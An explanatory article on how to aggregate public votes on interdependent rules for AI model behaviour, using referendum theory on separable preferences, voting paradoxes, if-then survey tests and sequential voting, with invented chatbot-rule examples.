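# How to combine public votes on linked rules for AI behaviour

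## What linked rules are and how the public comes to vote on them

Developers of AI models write documents describing how they want the models to behave. Some developers and researchers have asked the public to help choose the contents, and the simplest way to ask is to hold a separate yes-or-no vote on each rule. Many people cannot answer such a ballot well, because whether they want one rule depends on whether another passes. For example, someone may accept a chatbot giving detailed medication doses only if it checks the user's age. These are *linked rules*, meaning that the outcome on one affects what at least some voters want on another, or what they can consistently accept. In the 1990s, political scientists and mathematicians studied the same problem in state referendums, and much of the theory comes from their work.

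### Who writes the rules, and where the public comes in

The documents are called constitutions, model specifications or codes of conduct. As of late 2026, the best known come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its current constitution in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the text as a crucial part of training that directly affects how Claude behaves. VICE's *Claude’s Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026) names Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, as the main author, along with four other contributors. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that the document runs to 84 pages and that more than a dozen outsiders reviewed it.

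OpenAI has published versions of its Model Spec since 2024, most recently in October 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. The Spec has a fairly small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults. Users and the businesses that build on the models can override only the defaults.

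Microsoft's AI division held focus groups with members of the public while drafting its Humanist AI Code of Conduct. It released a first draft in September 2026 and opened it to comment for six weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). The company planned to revise the text before the end of the year and use it in developing models from 2027.

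The company makes the final decision in each case. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who was one of Anthropic's outside reviewers, said at a public event that Harvard Gazette covered that Anthropic does not claim to have a constitution in the lawyer's sense of one "flowing from the governed". The public gives advice, in various forms. Microsoft asked for comments. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people ranked four candidate answers to each of a set of prompts, and researchers then used the rankings to work out possible changes to the Spec. The closest thing to a vote on rules is asking people whether they agree or disagree with rules written as statements, as Anthropic did with a sample of Americans in 2023. A *rule*, in this sense, is a yes-or-no proposition about how an AI system should behave.

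Anthropic told VICE that its earlier constitution was "a list of standalone principles", and that it had moved to a text that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. A list of standalone principles suits a yes-or-no ballot. Voters can only accept or reject 84 pages of connected reasoning as a whole, so an organiser who wants votes on parts of such a text must first split it into separate statements. Splitting it probably makes the links harder for voters to see, because the passages that explain how one principle bears on another are the least likely to become ballot items.

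### Combinations

A ballot on several rules has one joint result. A *combination* is one complete set of answers to a group of rules, written in order, so YN means yes to the first rule and no to the second. Two rules have four combinations: YY, YN, NY and NN. Each additional rule doubles the number, because every combination can be followed by Y or N, so *k* rules have 2 to the power *k* combinations. Three rules have 8 and ten have 1,024. The 28 statewide propositions on California's November 1990 ballot had more than 268 million.

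A voter who votes on every rule submits exactly one combination, normally her favourite, so her ballot doesn't show how she ranks the others. Approval voting and the Borda count collect some of that information by having voters approve or rank whole combinations. They suit only small groups of rules because each added rule doubles the number of combinations.

### Independent and dependent preferences

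In an invented example, rule 1 is "give detailed medication doses" and rule 2 is "confirm first that the user is an adult". Rule 2 would apply to every question about medicines, so it would have some effect even if voters reject rule 1.

A voter, Dana, ranks the combinations like this, where ">" means "is better than":

YY > NN > NY > YN

She would most like the system to give doses after an age check. Her second choice is to have neither rule, since she considers an age check with no doses a nuisance. She least wants it to give doses to anyone who asks, including children. Whether she wants rule 2 therefore depends on whether rule 1 passes. If rule 1 passes, the choice is between YY and YN, and she prefers YY, so she wants rule 2. If rule 1 fails, the choice is between NY and NN, and she prefers NN, so she opposes rule 2. Likewise, she wants rule 1 if rule 2 passes (YY over NY) and opposes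 it if rule 2 fails (NN over YN).

Omar has a different order:

YY > NY > YN > NN

He wants the age check whether or not rule 1 passes, because he prefers YY to YN and NY to NN. He also wants doses whether or not the age check passes, because he prefers YY to NY and YN to NN.

Omar's preferences are *independent* and Dana's are *dependent*. *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, a mid-1990s paper by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, defines a voter's preferences as independent if, for every proposition, the voter wants it to pass or wants it to fail whatever happens to the others. The preferences are dependent if what the voter wants on even one proposition depends on what happens to the others.

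Dana and Omar will probably cast the same ballot, yes to both rules. Suppose that rule 1 then fails and rule 2 passes. Omar gets his second choice. Dana gets her third, and her own yes on rule 2 helped bring it about. She would have voted no on rule 2 had she known that rule 1 would fail. Brams and colleagues call this regret, and they attribute it to counting the votes on each rule separately. A separate count has to treat a yes on rule 2 as support for that rule whether or not rule 1 passes. This is correct for Omar but wrong for Dana, and the count can't distinguish between them because their ballots are identical. Opinion polls might help Dana predict the result on rule 1, but only imperfectly.

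With two rules, a quick test for dependence is to check where the voter ranks the opposite of their favourite combination (the one that differs on both rules).

| Place of the opposite | Example | What depends on what | Orders of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | YY > NY > YN > NN | Neither rule depends on the other | 8 |
| Third | YY > YN > NN > NY | One rule depends on the other | 8 |
| Second | YY > NN > NY > YN | Each rule depends on the other | 8 |

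A voter with the order in the middle row wants the system to give doses with or without an age check, and wants the check only if the system gives doses. She can vote on rule 1 with confidence and has trouble only with rule 2.

A voter's view of one rule can depend on another because she wants the two together, or because she wants only one of them. Brams and colleagues give Dana's order for a voter who considers longer prison sentences together with new prisons, where each measure makes sense alongside the other. They also describe a voter who likes two bond issues about equally but fears for the state's credit rating if both pass, and whose order is YN > NY > NN > YY. A similar pair of rules for a chatbot would be "add a safety warning to every answer about medicines" and "advise the user to see a doctor in every answer about medicines". Many people might want one of these but find the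 two together tiresome. Such a voter has no good way to vote on the rules separately, because two yes votes could help to produce her worst result, and two no votes her second worst.

### How many orders are independent

Four combinations can be ranked in 24 strict orders, meaning orders without ties. Brams and colleagues count 8 of these, or one third, as independent. Three rules give eight combinations and 40,320 strict orders, of which 384 are independent, less than 1%. The share falls steeply because independence imposes many conditions at once. If a voter's preferences are independent, changing any one answer away from her favourite combination must make the result worse for her, whatever the other answers are. Two orders meet this condition for each of the four possible favourites with two rules, and 48 orders meet it for each of the eight possible favourites with three rules.

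The share of possible orders that are dependent, 67% for two rules and 99% for three, would match the share of voters with dependent preferences only if every order were equally likely. Brams and colleagues write that this is "surely not the case" for the Californian ballot they studied. Hardly anybody would hold many of the 40,320 possible orders for three rules. For example, Brams and colleagues guess that relatively few people would put YYY first and NNN second, ahead of every mixed result. Opinions on rules for AI are also likely to follow broader attitudes, such as a general taste for caution, and a voter who simply wants as many cautious rules as possible has independent preferences. The counts do show that independence is a demanding condition, which an organiser should not take for granted. The only way to learn how common dependence is among voters on a particular list of rules is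 to ask them.

Many authors write "separable" and "nonseparable" where this account has "independent" and "dependent", but they do not all mean the same thing. *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, a textbook chapter on referendums, uses a stricter test than the one above. It calls preferences separable only if the voter's ranking within every *group* of proposals stays the same whatever happens to the proposals outside the group. Its example is a person choosing dessert ingredients from chocolate syrup, milk and ice cream. This person always prefers having an ingredient to not having it, so each ingredient passes the test on its own. But if only one of syrup and milk is available, the person wants syrup when there is ice cream, to make a sundae, and milk when there is none, because a glass of milk is better than a glass of syrup. Syrup and milk therefore fail the test as a pair, since their ranking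 depends on the ice cream. The strict and loose tests are equivalent for two rules, but for three rules only 96 of the 384 independent orders pass the strict one. The loose test is the relevant one for a yes-or-no ballot, because a voter who passes it can answer each rule without fear of regret.

### Links in preference, in logic and in practice

Dana's difficulty comes from what she wants. This is a link *in preference*, which depends on the person, so rules 1 and 2 are linked for Dana but not for Omar. Two rules that share a subject may be linked in this way, but reading the ballot closely will not settle whether they are.

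A link *in logic* comes from the rules' wording and applies to every voter. For example, no one can consistently accept both "never refuse a medical question" and "refuse medical questions from children", whatever they feel about the two rules. Three or more rules can clash in this way even when no two of them do, which makes the problem harder to spot on a long list. Judgement aggregation is the study of how to combine people's yes-or-no judgements on propositions linked in this way.

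The remaining kind is a link *in practice*, where two rules do not contradict each other on paper but a system cannot follow both in some situation it will meet. One example is the pair "confirm first that the user is an adult" and "never ask users for personal information". A system can obey both if users have accounts that already record their age, but it may have no way to do so in an app without accounts. The link can therefore appear or disappear when the product changes. Voters will often be unaware of it, and the developer may be the only one who knows.

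Practical links are probably common in the existing documents. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Model Spec rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, approves of all five but says they are "frequently in conflict". Developers deal with such conflicts by ranking policies and instructions. OpenAI gives each one a level of authority and wants the model to follow the higher one when two clash. A hard safety rule therefore overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, while a user's request to be made fun of generally overrides a lower-ranking policy against abuse. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft's draft similarly ranks the code first, then the policies of the business that operates the model, then the user's instructions.

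The effect of a yes vote therefore depends on where the rule will stand in the ranking, but a plain yes-or-no ballot doesn't show voters the ranking or let them give an opinion on it. A person who approves both "respect the user's wishes" and "prevent harm" hasn't said which should take priority when the two conflict, and those are the cases where the rules most affect what the AI does.

Voters who learn that two rules are linked in practice may well change their answers, and the rules then become linked in their preferences too. A voter who learns that an age check means collecting personal data might decide that she wants only one of the two rules. If nobody tells her, she will vote as if they were unrelated. OpenAI lists a similar limitation of its 2025 exercise. Participants judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, so they could give an opinion on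 erotica without considering child safety.

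## Counting each rule separately

Under *separate majority voting*, the organiser counts the votes on each rule separately and adopts every rule that gets more yes votes than no votes. State referendums work this way, and it is the obvious method for a list of rules about AI. Conitzer and Xia write in *Paradoxes of Multiple Elections* that many real votes use it "presumably because of its simplicity". With ten rules, a voter answers ten short questions instead of comparing 1,024 combinations, and she can skip any question she has no opinion on. The organiser needs only the yes and no totals for each rule, and can defend each adopted rule on the grounds that more voters wanted it than opposed it.

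The method also gives voters with independent preferences no reason to vote tactically. Omar wants the age check whatever happens to the rule on medication doses, so voting for it can only help him. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* shows more generally that if every voter's preferences are separable, no voter can guarantee a better outcome by voting for anything other than her favourite combination. Voters with dependent preferences have no such assurance, and separate counting can give them very bad results.

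### Three cautions for health answers

In an invented example, a developer asks 100 people to vote on three rules for how an assistant answers health questions:

1. Add a warning.
2. Ask a clarifying question first.
3. Refer the user to a professional.

Each voter wants two of these cautions and thinks that all three together make the assistant useless. With all three, someone who asked whether she could take ibuprofen for a cold would have to answer a question, read a warning and then be told to ask a pharmacist. The voters fall into three groups, each wanting a different pair of cautions.

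| Place | Group A (40 voters) | Group B (35 voters) | Group C (25 voters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | YYN | YNY | NYY |
| 2nd | YNY | YYN | YYN |
| 3rd | NYY | NYY | YNY |
| 4th | YNN | YNN | NYN |
| 5th | NYN | NNY | NNY |
| 6th | NNY | NYN | YNN |
| 7th | NNN | NNN | NNN |
| 8th | YYY | YYY | YYY |

Suppose each voter votes on every rule according to their favourite combination. The warning gets 75 yes votes, from groups A and B. The clarifying question gets 65, from A and C, and the referral gets 60, from B and C. All three rules pass, so the developer adopts YYY, which all 100 voters rank last, below having no cautions at all.

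YYN would have been a much better result. It is the first choice of group A and the second choice of everyone else. It beats YNY by 65 votes to 35, NYY by 75 to 25, and each of the other combinations by 100 to 0. This makes it the *Condorcet winner*, the combination that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. YYY is the *Condorcet loser*, because it loses to every other combination.

Each voter wants each caution if at most one of the other two passes, and opposes it if both do, but the ballot doesn't let her express that condition. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* gives a similar example, in which three roommates vote on buying a grill, a foosball table and faster internet. They like all three ideas but believe they can't afford all of them. Each votes for two, and all three purchases are approved.

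Two rules are enough to produce a result almost as bad. *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains* (Lang and Xia, 2009) describes five people voting on a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two most want the pool alone, two most want the court alone, and the fifth wants both. Each facility gets three of the five votes, so both are built, which the first four voters consider the worst outcome. The two facilities could not both win a majority unless someone voted for both, because the yes votes would otherwise total no more than the number of voters.

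These examples assume that people vote as if they will get their favourite combination, which Lang and Xia call reporting preferences "optimistically". They say the assumption has some experimental support but remains arbitrary. For example, a voter might put YYY first but rank every other combination that includes rule 1 at the bottom. She wants rule 1 only if both other rules pass, so she would have to be very optimistic to vote for it.

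Voters who take into account how the other rules are likely to turn out can do better or worse. If 11 members of group B voted no on rule 3 (referrals), it would fail by 51 votes to 49, and they would get YYN, their second choice, instead of their last. But if all 100 voters voted no on each rule because they expected the other two to pass, all three would fail and everyone would get their seventh choice. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, call this a "political exposure problem" and point out that a voter should estimate the other issues' chances assuming her own vote is decisive. Few people will do this for a list of chatbot rules.

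### What the totals hide

An organiser who saw only the totals of 75, 65 and 60 would have no reason to worry. The same totals could come from an electorate in which 60 people want all three cautions, 5 want only the first two, 10 want only the warning and 25 want none. YYY would then be the first choice of a clear majority. Lang and Xia, citing earlier work by Saari and Sieberg, attribute the paradoxes to the information lost when an organiser splits each ballot into separate answers.

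The totals can sometimes show that at least some people voted for the whole winning combination. Every ballot that differs from that combination contains at least one losing vote, so there can't be more of these ballots than losing votes. In the three-cautions example, the losing votes are 25, 35 and 40, which add up to 100, so it is possible that nobody voted for YYY. If each rule had passed with 90% instead, the losing votes would add up to 30% of the electorate, and at least 70% of voters must have chosen YYY. The check becomes weaker as the list grows. Ten rules that each pass with 90% don't guarantee that anyone voted for the whole set. An organiser who keeps the complete ballots can count how many match the winning combination.

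### The vote-aggregation paradox

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, studied winning combinations that few or no voters chose. The *vote-aggregation paradox* occurs when the combination that wins rule by rule is the one that the fewest voters voted for, or ties for the fewest. If the winner has to be alone in last place, the smallest example with three rules has 13 voters:

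| Combination | YYY | YYN | YNY | YNN | NYY | NYN | NNY | NNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Rule 1 fails by 7 votes to 6, and rules 2 and 3 pass by 7 to 6. The winning combination, NYY, is the only one with no votes. If ties for last place count, three voters are enough for the winner to come last, with one each for YYN, YNY and NYY. The three-cautions example is a larger version of this case, in which YYY wins but ties with four other combinations on zero votes.

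NYY wins because nine of the 13 voters chose a combination that differs from it on only one rule. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker call this indirect support, as distinct from the direct support of people who vote for the winning combination itself. A direct vote supports the combination on all three rules. An indirect vote supports it on two rules and opposes it on one, for a net gain of one. A direct vote is therefore worth three indirect ones, which makes separate counting equivalent to a kind of Borda count. A combination with enough indirect votes can still win without any direct ones.

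The exact condition for three rules compares the votes for each combination with the votes for its opposite. For YYY to win, the relevant margins are:

- *d* = votes for YYY minus votes for NNN
- *a* = votes for YYN minus votes for NNY
- *b* = votes for YNY minus votes for NYN
- *c* = votes for NYY minus votes for YNN

The yes side leads by *d + a + b − c* on rule 1, by *d + a − b + c* on rule 2 and by *d − a + b + c* on rule 3. All three leads are positive exactly when

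*d + a + b + c* > 2 × (the largest of *a*, *b* and *c*).

If YYY has the fewest votes, *d* is zero or negative, so the other three margins must all be positive and fairly close in size. In the three-cautions example, *d* is 0 and the other margins are 40, 35 and 25. They add up to 100, which is more than twice the largest. YYY wins only because no group makes up half of the electorate. If group A had 51 members, the referral rule would get only 49 votes and YYN would win. An organiser should therefore be most suspicious of a group of similar rules when most people want some of them but disagree about which to leave out.

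#### Two rules

With two rules and no abstentions, the full paradox is impossible. If YY wins, the yes votes on rule 1 (YY and YN) outnumber the no votes (NY and NN), and the yes votes on rule 2 (YY and NY) outnumber the no votes (YN and NN). Adding the two inequalities cancels YN and NY and leaves YY with more votes than NN, so YY can't come last. But if two people vote YN, two vote NY and one votes YY, both rules pass by 3 to 2 even though YY comes third.

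Abstentions make the full paradox possible even with two rules. Brams and colleagues give an example with 15 voters. Three vote YN, three vote NY and one votes NN. Three vote yes on rule 1 and skip rule 2, and another three vote yes on rule 2 and skip rule 1. Of the last two, one votes no on rule 1 only and the other votes no on rule 2 only. Both rules pass by 6 votes to 5, although nobody voted YY. Organisers who offer a "no opinion" button risk this outcome.

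#### Four rules or more

With four rules, the winner can have no votes while its exact opposite has the most. Brams and colleagues call this a complete reversal. In one of their examples, 11 voters cast these ballots:

| Combination | YYYN | YYNY | YNYY | NYYY | NNNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Every rule passes by 6 votes to 5, so YYYY wins even though nobody voted for it and NNNN is the most popular ballot. This complete reversal can't happen with three rules. If NNN had the most votes and YYY the fewest, NNN's lead over YYY would be at least as large as any of *a*, *b* or *c*, which would cancel so much of YYY's indirect support that YYY couldn't win. With four rules, the reversal is less damning than it sounds, because only three of the 11 voters chose NNNN and the other eight agreed with the winning combination on three of the four rules.

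Near agreement of this kind is not guaranteed either. Scarsini (1998), in *A strong paradox of multiple elections*, showed that the winning combination and all those close to it can receive no votes. For example, suppose five people vote on five rules and cast the ballots YYYNN, NYYYN, NNYYY, YNNYY and YYNNY. Each rule passes by 3 to 2, so the winner is YYYYY, but nobody voted for it or for any combination that differs from it on just one rule. Because most votes on every rule agree with the result, voters on average agree with more than half of the winning answers, but most voters can still disagree with most of them (Anscombe's paradox).

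### Real votes

In November 1990, Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. Brams and colleagues analysed about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County, where 11 of the propositions won a majority and 17 did not. None of the ballots matched all 28 county results.

This is a case of the paradox, but weak evidence of a problem. Brams and colleagues themselves call it "no great surprise". With 268 million possible combinations and fewer than 2 million voters, over 99% of combinations were bound to get no votes. Anyone who skipped a proposition also could not match the winning combination, and between 7.1% and 16.3% of voters skipped each one. The most common ballot, with all 28 propositions left blank, was cast by only 1.75% of voters. Another 1.72% voted no on everything, and 0.29% followed all the recommendations of the *Los Angeles Times*.

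On a long ballot, it means little if no voter chose the winning combination, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority on each proposition, independently of the others, and nobody abstains. The chance of agreeing on all 28 is about one in 1.6 million, so we would expect roughly one matching ballot in the whole county. With ten rules, the chance is about 0.6%, or six people in an electorate of 1,000. Shorter groups of related questions are a fairer test. On three environmental bond measures from the same ballot, the winning combination was the fifth most common of the eight possible combinations.

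In 1993 the US House of Representatives voted on President Clinton's budget in August and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in November. Brams and colleagues found that 36% of members voted no on the budget and yes on NAFTA, 32% did the reverse, 18% voted yes on both (YY) and 14% voted no on both. Both bills passed, so YY won, although it was only the third most common of the four combinations, the lowest possible place for a winner on two questions.

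The low figure reflects two different coalitions. No Republicans and 84% of Democrats voted for the budget, while 75% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats voted for NAFTA. The figure isn't evidence that the House disliked the combined result. The votes were three months apart, so members knew the budget had passed when they voted on NAFTA. If members' views on each bill didn't depend on whether the other passed, the majority that passed each bill would have preferred YY to passing only the other bill.

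It is hard to say how often winning combinations do this badly. Brams and colleagues looked at US federal elections, treating each congressional district as a single voter. In 1976 the winning combination, a Democratic president, Senate and House, was also the most common, with 40.8% of districts. In 1980 the winning combination, a Republican president and Senate with a Democratic House, came fourth out of eight, with 14.3%. In ten comparisons of two offices between 1976 and 1992, some by district and some by state, the winning combination always came first or second. However, Brams and colleagues acknowledge that treating a whole district or state as one voter probably hides many mixed ballots, so these figures may understate the problem.

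### Few first-choice votes do not show rejection

Brams and colleagues write that the paradox in their 13-voter example shows only that, if people voted sincerely, the winning combination is nobody's first choice. Most voters might still prefer it to the combinations that got more votes.

A second electorate of 100 people could cast exactly the same ballots on the three cautions as the first: 40 for YYN, 35 for YNY and 25 for NYY. Suppose these people have independent preferences, and each likes two of the cautions and finds the third a slight nuisance. Each then ranks YYY second. YYY is the Condorcet winner in this electorate, because it beats YYN by 60 votes to 40, YNY by 65 to 35, NYY by 75 to 25 and everything else by 100 to 0.

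Separate majority voting therefore gives the first electorate a terrible result and the second an excellent one. Recounting the ballots by combination would not help, because the two electorates cast identical ballots. The organiser would have to ask voters another question, such as whether they would rather have all three cautions or none.

Conitzer and Xia make a similar criticism. They note that the paradox can arise even when every voter has independent preferences, but they call its impact "arguably limited" because it concerns only first choices. They ask instead how far the winner can fall short on measures that use the whole ranking. In the worst case, even with independent preferences, the best available Borda score exceeds the winner's by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of combinations. They do not claim that this is typical. But if all voters have independent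 preferences, rank the rules in the same order of importance, and care more about each rule than about all the less important ones together, a Condorcet winner always exists and separate counting selects it.

### What independence guarantees

The stronger case against separate counting uses voters' full rankings. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, showed that when some voters have dependent preferences, separate majority votes can fail to choose a Condorcet winner. They can even choose a Condorcet loser, or a combination that every voter ranks last. The three-cautions example has all of these faults. Lacy and Niou also give an empirical example of one such paradox, from a vote on the Internet.

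*Trouble in Direct Democracy* notes that when voters have independent preferences, separate counting selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. If two combinations differ on only one rule, a voter with independent preferences chooses between them the same way she votes on that rule. A majority prefers the Condorcet winner to any combination that differs from it on one rule, so a majority must also have voted for the Condorcet winner's answer on that rule. This is true of every rule, so the separate count selects the Condorcet winner. By the same reasoning, whatever wins the separate count beats every combination that differs from it on one rule, so it can't be a Condorcet loser or everyone's last choice.

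The guarantee applies only if *all* voters have independent preferences. An exercise in *Trouble in Direct Democracy* asks readers to show that one exception can be enough. With 1,001 voters, the preferences could be:

- 500 voters: YN > NN > YY > NY
- 500 voters: NY > NN > YY > YN
- 1 voter: YY > NN > YN > NY

Only the last voter has dependent preferences. Counted separately, both rules pass by 501 votes to 500, so YY wins. But in head-to-head votes, NN beats YN and NY by 501 to 500, and it beats YY by 1,000 to 1.

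This can happen even when every voter's preferences are independent. Suppose the one dependent voter had the independent order YY > YN > NY > NN instead. YY would still win the separate count, and the other 1,000 voters would still prefer NN to YY. The theorem would hold only because there would no longer be a Condorcet winner. NN would lose to YN by one vote, YN to YY by one vote, and YY to NN by 1,000 to 1. Independence rules out the worst failures, but it still allows a result that almost everybody would exchange for another.

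With three rules, a separate count can choose a combination that every voter likes less than some particular alternative. Lang and Xia point out that such a *Pareto-dominated* result is possible even when preferences are independent. Suppose that three equal groups each strongly want a different rule and mildly dislike the other two. Every rule fails by two to one, giving NNN, though everyone would prefer YYY because the rule they want matters more to them than the two they dislike. This happens because a yes-or-no vote does not record strength of feeling, and it can happen even when the rules are not linked.

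The share of people with dependent preferences varies greatly between pairs of issues. *Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections* (Lacy and Niou, 2013) reports a 2004 survey that asked Americans what they wanted on one issue given different outcomes on another. About 54% changed their answer on taxes depending on education spending. The tax question had seven possible answers, so some of these people may have moved only one step and would have cast the same yes-or-no vote either way. About 25% changed their answer on immigration depending on whether there was a national health insurance plan, but only 5% changed their answer on same-sex marriage depending on the rules for same-sex adoption. An organiser judging by subject alone would probably have expected more people to link marriage with adoption than immigration with health insurance.

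## Finding the links and voting on rules in order

Subject matter is a poor guide to which rules are linked, so an organiser has to look for links by asking people before choosing how to hold the vote. Rules with no important links can go on an ordinary ballot, while linked rules should be put in small groups. Within each group, the organiser can hold a vote on one rule at a time, announcing each result before the next vote, or collect every voter's if-then answers in one sitting.

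### Why correlated votes are not enough

An organiser who has ballots from an earlier exercise might search them for pairs of rules that people tend to answer the same way. This search can flag rules that aren't linked and miss rules that are. Suppose half of the voters hold the order YY > YN > NY > NN and the other half hold NN > NY > YN > YY. Each voter gives the same answer to both rules, so the correlation is perfect, yet every voter has independent preferences. A general preference for caution could produce this pattern across a list of safety rules.

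Now suppose four equal groups of voters each have a different favourite combination of the two rules, and each group's second choice reverses its first on both rules. Correlation only shows whether the same people want both rules, so it is zero here even though every voter's preference on each rule depends on whether the other is adopted.

### The if-then test

The direct test is to ask a pilot sample two questions: "If rule 1 passes, do you want rule 2?" and "If rule 1 fails, do you want rule 2?" Each person's answers fall into one of four patterns. Here are invented results from 200 people for the rules on medication doses (rule 1) and the age check (rule 2).

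| Wants rule 2 if rule 1 passes | Wants rule 2 if rule 1 fails | People | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 70 | Wants the age check either way |
| Yes | No | 60 | Wants it only alongside doses |
| No | Yes | 10 | Wants it only without doses |
| No | No | 60 | Opposes it either way |

The 70 people in the two middle rows, 35% of the sample, have dependent preferences. The link also changes the majority's answer. Of the 200 people, 130 want the age check if rule 1 passes, but only 80 do if it fails. These two rules should clearly be treated as linked.

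Lacy and Niou used this method in their 2004 survey. They asked people what should happen to taxes, then what should happen to taxes if the government cut education spending by 25%, and if it raised education spending by 25%. Half of the sample answered the two conditional questions first.

Their results show why the same person must answer both conditional questions. On Medicare, the US health programme for older people, 18.5% wanted spending to move in the same direction as defence spending and 17.6% wanted it to move in the opposite direction. More than a third of people changed their answer, but the changes nearly cancelled out. An organiser who asked half the sample the "if it passes" question and the other half the "if it fails" question, and compared the totals, could easily miss a link like this.

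For each pair of rules, the organiser should also ask whether people's answer on each rule depends on the other. In the same survey, 13.7% of people changed their answer on banning assault weapons depending on whether there were background checks for gun owners, but only 3.2% changed their answer on background checks depending on the ban. A lopsided link like this suggests an order for the vote, with background checks first.

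A pilot that mostly attracts people with firm opinions about AI could also understate the links. On nine of the 12 questions, ideological moderates were more likely than other people to have dependent preferences. On taxes and education, 59.5% of moderates had them, compared with 48.5% of other people.

A simpler check is to show the rules in one order to a random half of the sample and in the reverse order to the other half. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (Lacy, 2001) reports two survey experiments in which dependent preferences explained why answers changed with question order, while political information, partisanship and ideology did not. *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses*, which draws on a telephone survey in Franklin County, Ohio, reports order effects on issues where people had dependent preferences and none on issues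 where most people had independent ones. If support for a rule shifts with its position on the page, the organiser should follow up with the if-then questions. If support doesn't shift, the rules may still be linked, because effects in opposite directions can cancel. Order effects are also a reason to randomise the order on any ballot that asks about linked rules all at once.

The questions in the if-then test may make people link rules they hadn't linked before. Lacy's *Does Answering Survey Questions Create Nonseparable Preferences?* describes an experiment on this problem, in which people listed the issues that came to mind when they thought about a particular issue, at the start of a survey and again at the end. A sensible precaution is to keep the pilot sample separate from the people who will vote.

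### From pairs to groups

Ten rules make 45 pairs, and testing each pair in both directions takes four questions, for a total of 180. Lacy and Niou had a similar problem fitting 12 issues into a 20-minute survey, so they paired each issue with only one other. An organiser with a larger sample can divide the pairs among respondents. If 900 people each answer questions about five pairs, everyone gets 20 questions and each pair gets 100 respondents. A measured share of 20% then has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a strong link from a negligible one.

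Next, the organiser groups the rules whose links could change a result. If 80% want rule 2 when rule 1 passes and 70% want it when rule 1 fails, rule 2 will almost certainly pass anyway. The organiser can leave the two rules ungrouped, though some voters who switched will have regrets. The age check in the table is different, because its majority flips. Groups should stay at two or three rules where possible, since the number of if-then questions grows quickly. If a chain of links connects five or six rules, the organiser can cut it at the weakest link or reword a rule.

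Rewording a rule can make a two-way link one-way. Suppose rule 2 said "confirm that the user is an adult before giving medication doses". It would have no effect if rule 1 failed, so every voter could decide on it by assuming that rule 1 had passed. Dana, who wants doses only with an age check, could safely vote yes. Her view of rule 1 would still depend on whether rule 2 passed, so the organiser should hold the vote on rule 2 first.

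Testing rules in pairs can miss a link that involves three rules. For example, voters want any two of the three cautions but not all three. A survey might ask these voters whether they want the clarifying question if the warning passes, and whether they want it if the warning fails. Anyone who assumes that the referral will fail answers yes both times, so the pair looks unlinked. For a family of similar rules, it is better to ask "If all the others pass, do you still want this one?" This takes only one question per rule, and here all 100 voters would answer no to each.

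### One rule at a time

In *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, Endriss (2024) lists five approaches to voting on several issues. Voters can vote directly on combinations, or choose from a few combinations that the organiser selected in advance. The organiser can also ask voters only for their favourite combinations and count them in a more sophisticated way. In the other two approaches, voters answer questions about single rules. They either vote on the rules in sequence or state their preferences in a compact form, such as if-then answers.

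In *sequential voting*, people vote on one rule, the organiser announces the result, and they then vote on the next rule knowing what has already passed. With a simple majority at each step, the three-cautions electorate gets a much better result this way than under separate counting. Suppose each voter always aims for the best combination still possible, and the warning comes first. Groups A and B, whose favourites include the warning, pass it by 75 to 25. Group C can no longer get its favourite, NYY, so it turns to its second choice, YYN. A and C therefore vote for the clarifying question, which passes by 65 to 35. The last vote is between YYN and YYY, and all 100 voters reject the referral.

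There are six possible orders:

| First vote | Second vote | Third vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, 75–25 | Clarifying question, 65–35 | Referral, 0–100 | YYN |
| Warning, 75–25 | Referral, 35–65 | Clarifying question, 100–0 | YYN |
| Clarifying question, 65–35 | Warning, 75–25 | Referral, 0–100 | YYN |
| Clarifying question, 65–35 | Referral, 25–75 | Warning, 100–0 | YYN |
| Referral, 60–40 | Warning, 75–25 | Clarifying question, 0–100 | YNY |
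| Referral, 60–40 | Clarifying question, 25–75 | Warning, 100–0 | YNY |

Every order avoids YYY. If people vote honestly in the final round, a sequence can't end at a combination that everyone ranks last or at a Condorcet loser. The final round is a head-to-head vote between two complete combinations, and a combination of either kind would lose it.

The order still decides which of two combinations wins. Voting first on the warning or the clarifying question leads to YYN, the Condorcet winner, while voting first on the referral leads to YNY, which a majority likes less. A developer who wanted the assistant to send people to professionals, perhaps to limit its legal liability, could get that result by putting the referral first, and voters would see nothing odd in the ballot.

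### When an order is safe

The problem in the last two rows starts with the first vote. Group C supports the referral because it hopes for NYY, but whether it wants the referral depends on two later votes. An order is safe for honest voters if each voter's preference on each rule depends only on rules already decided. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) call such preferences "legal" for the order in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*.

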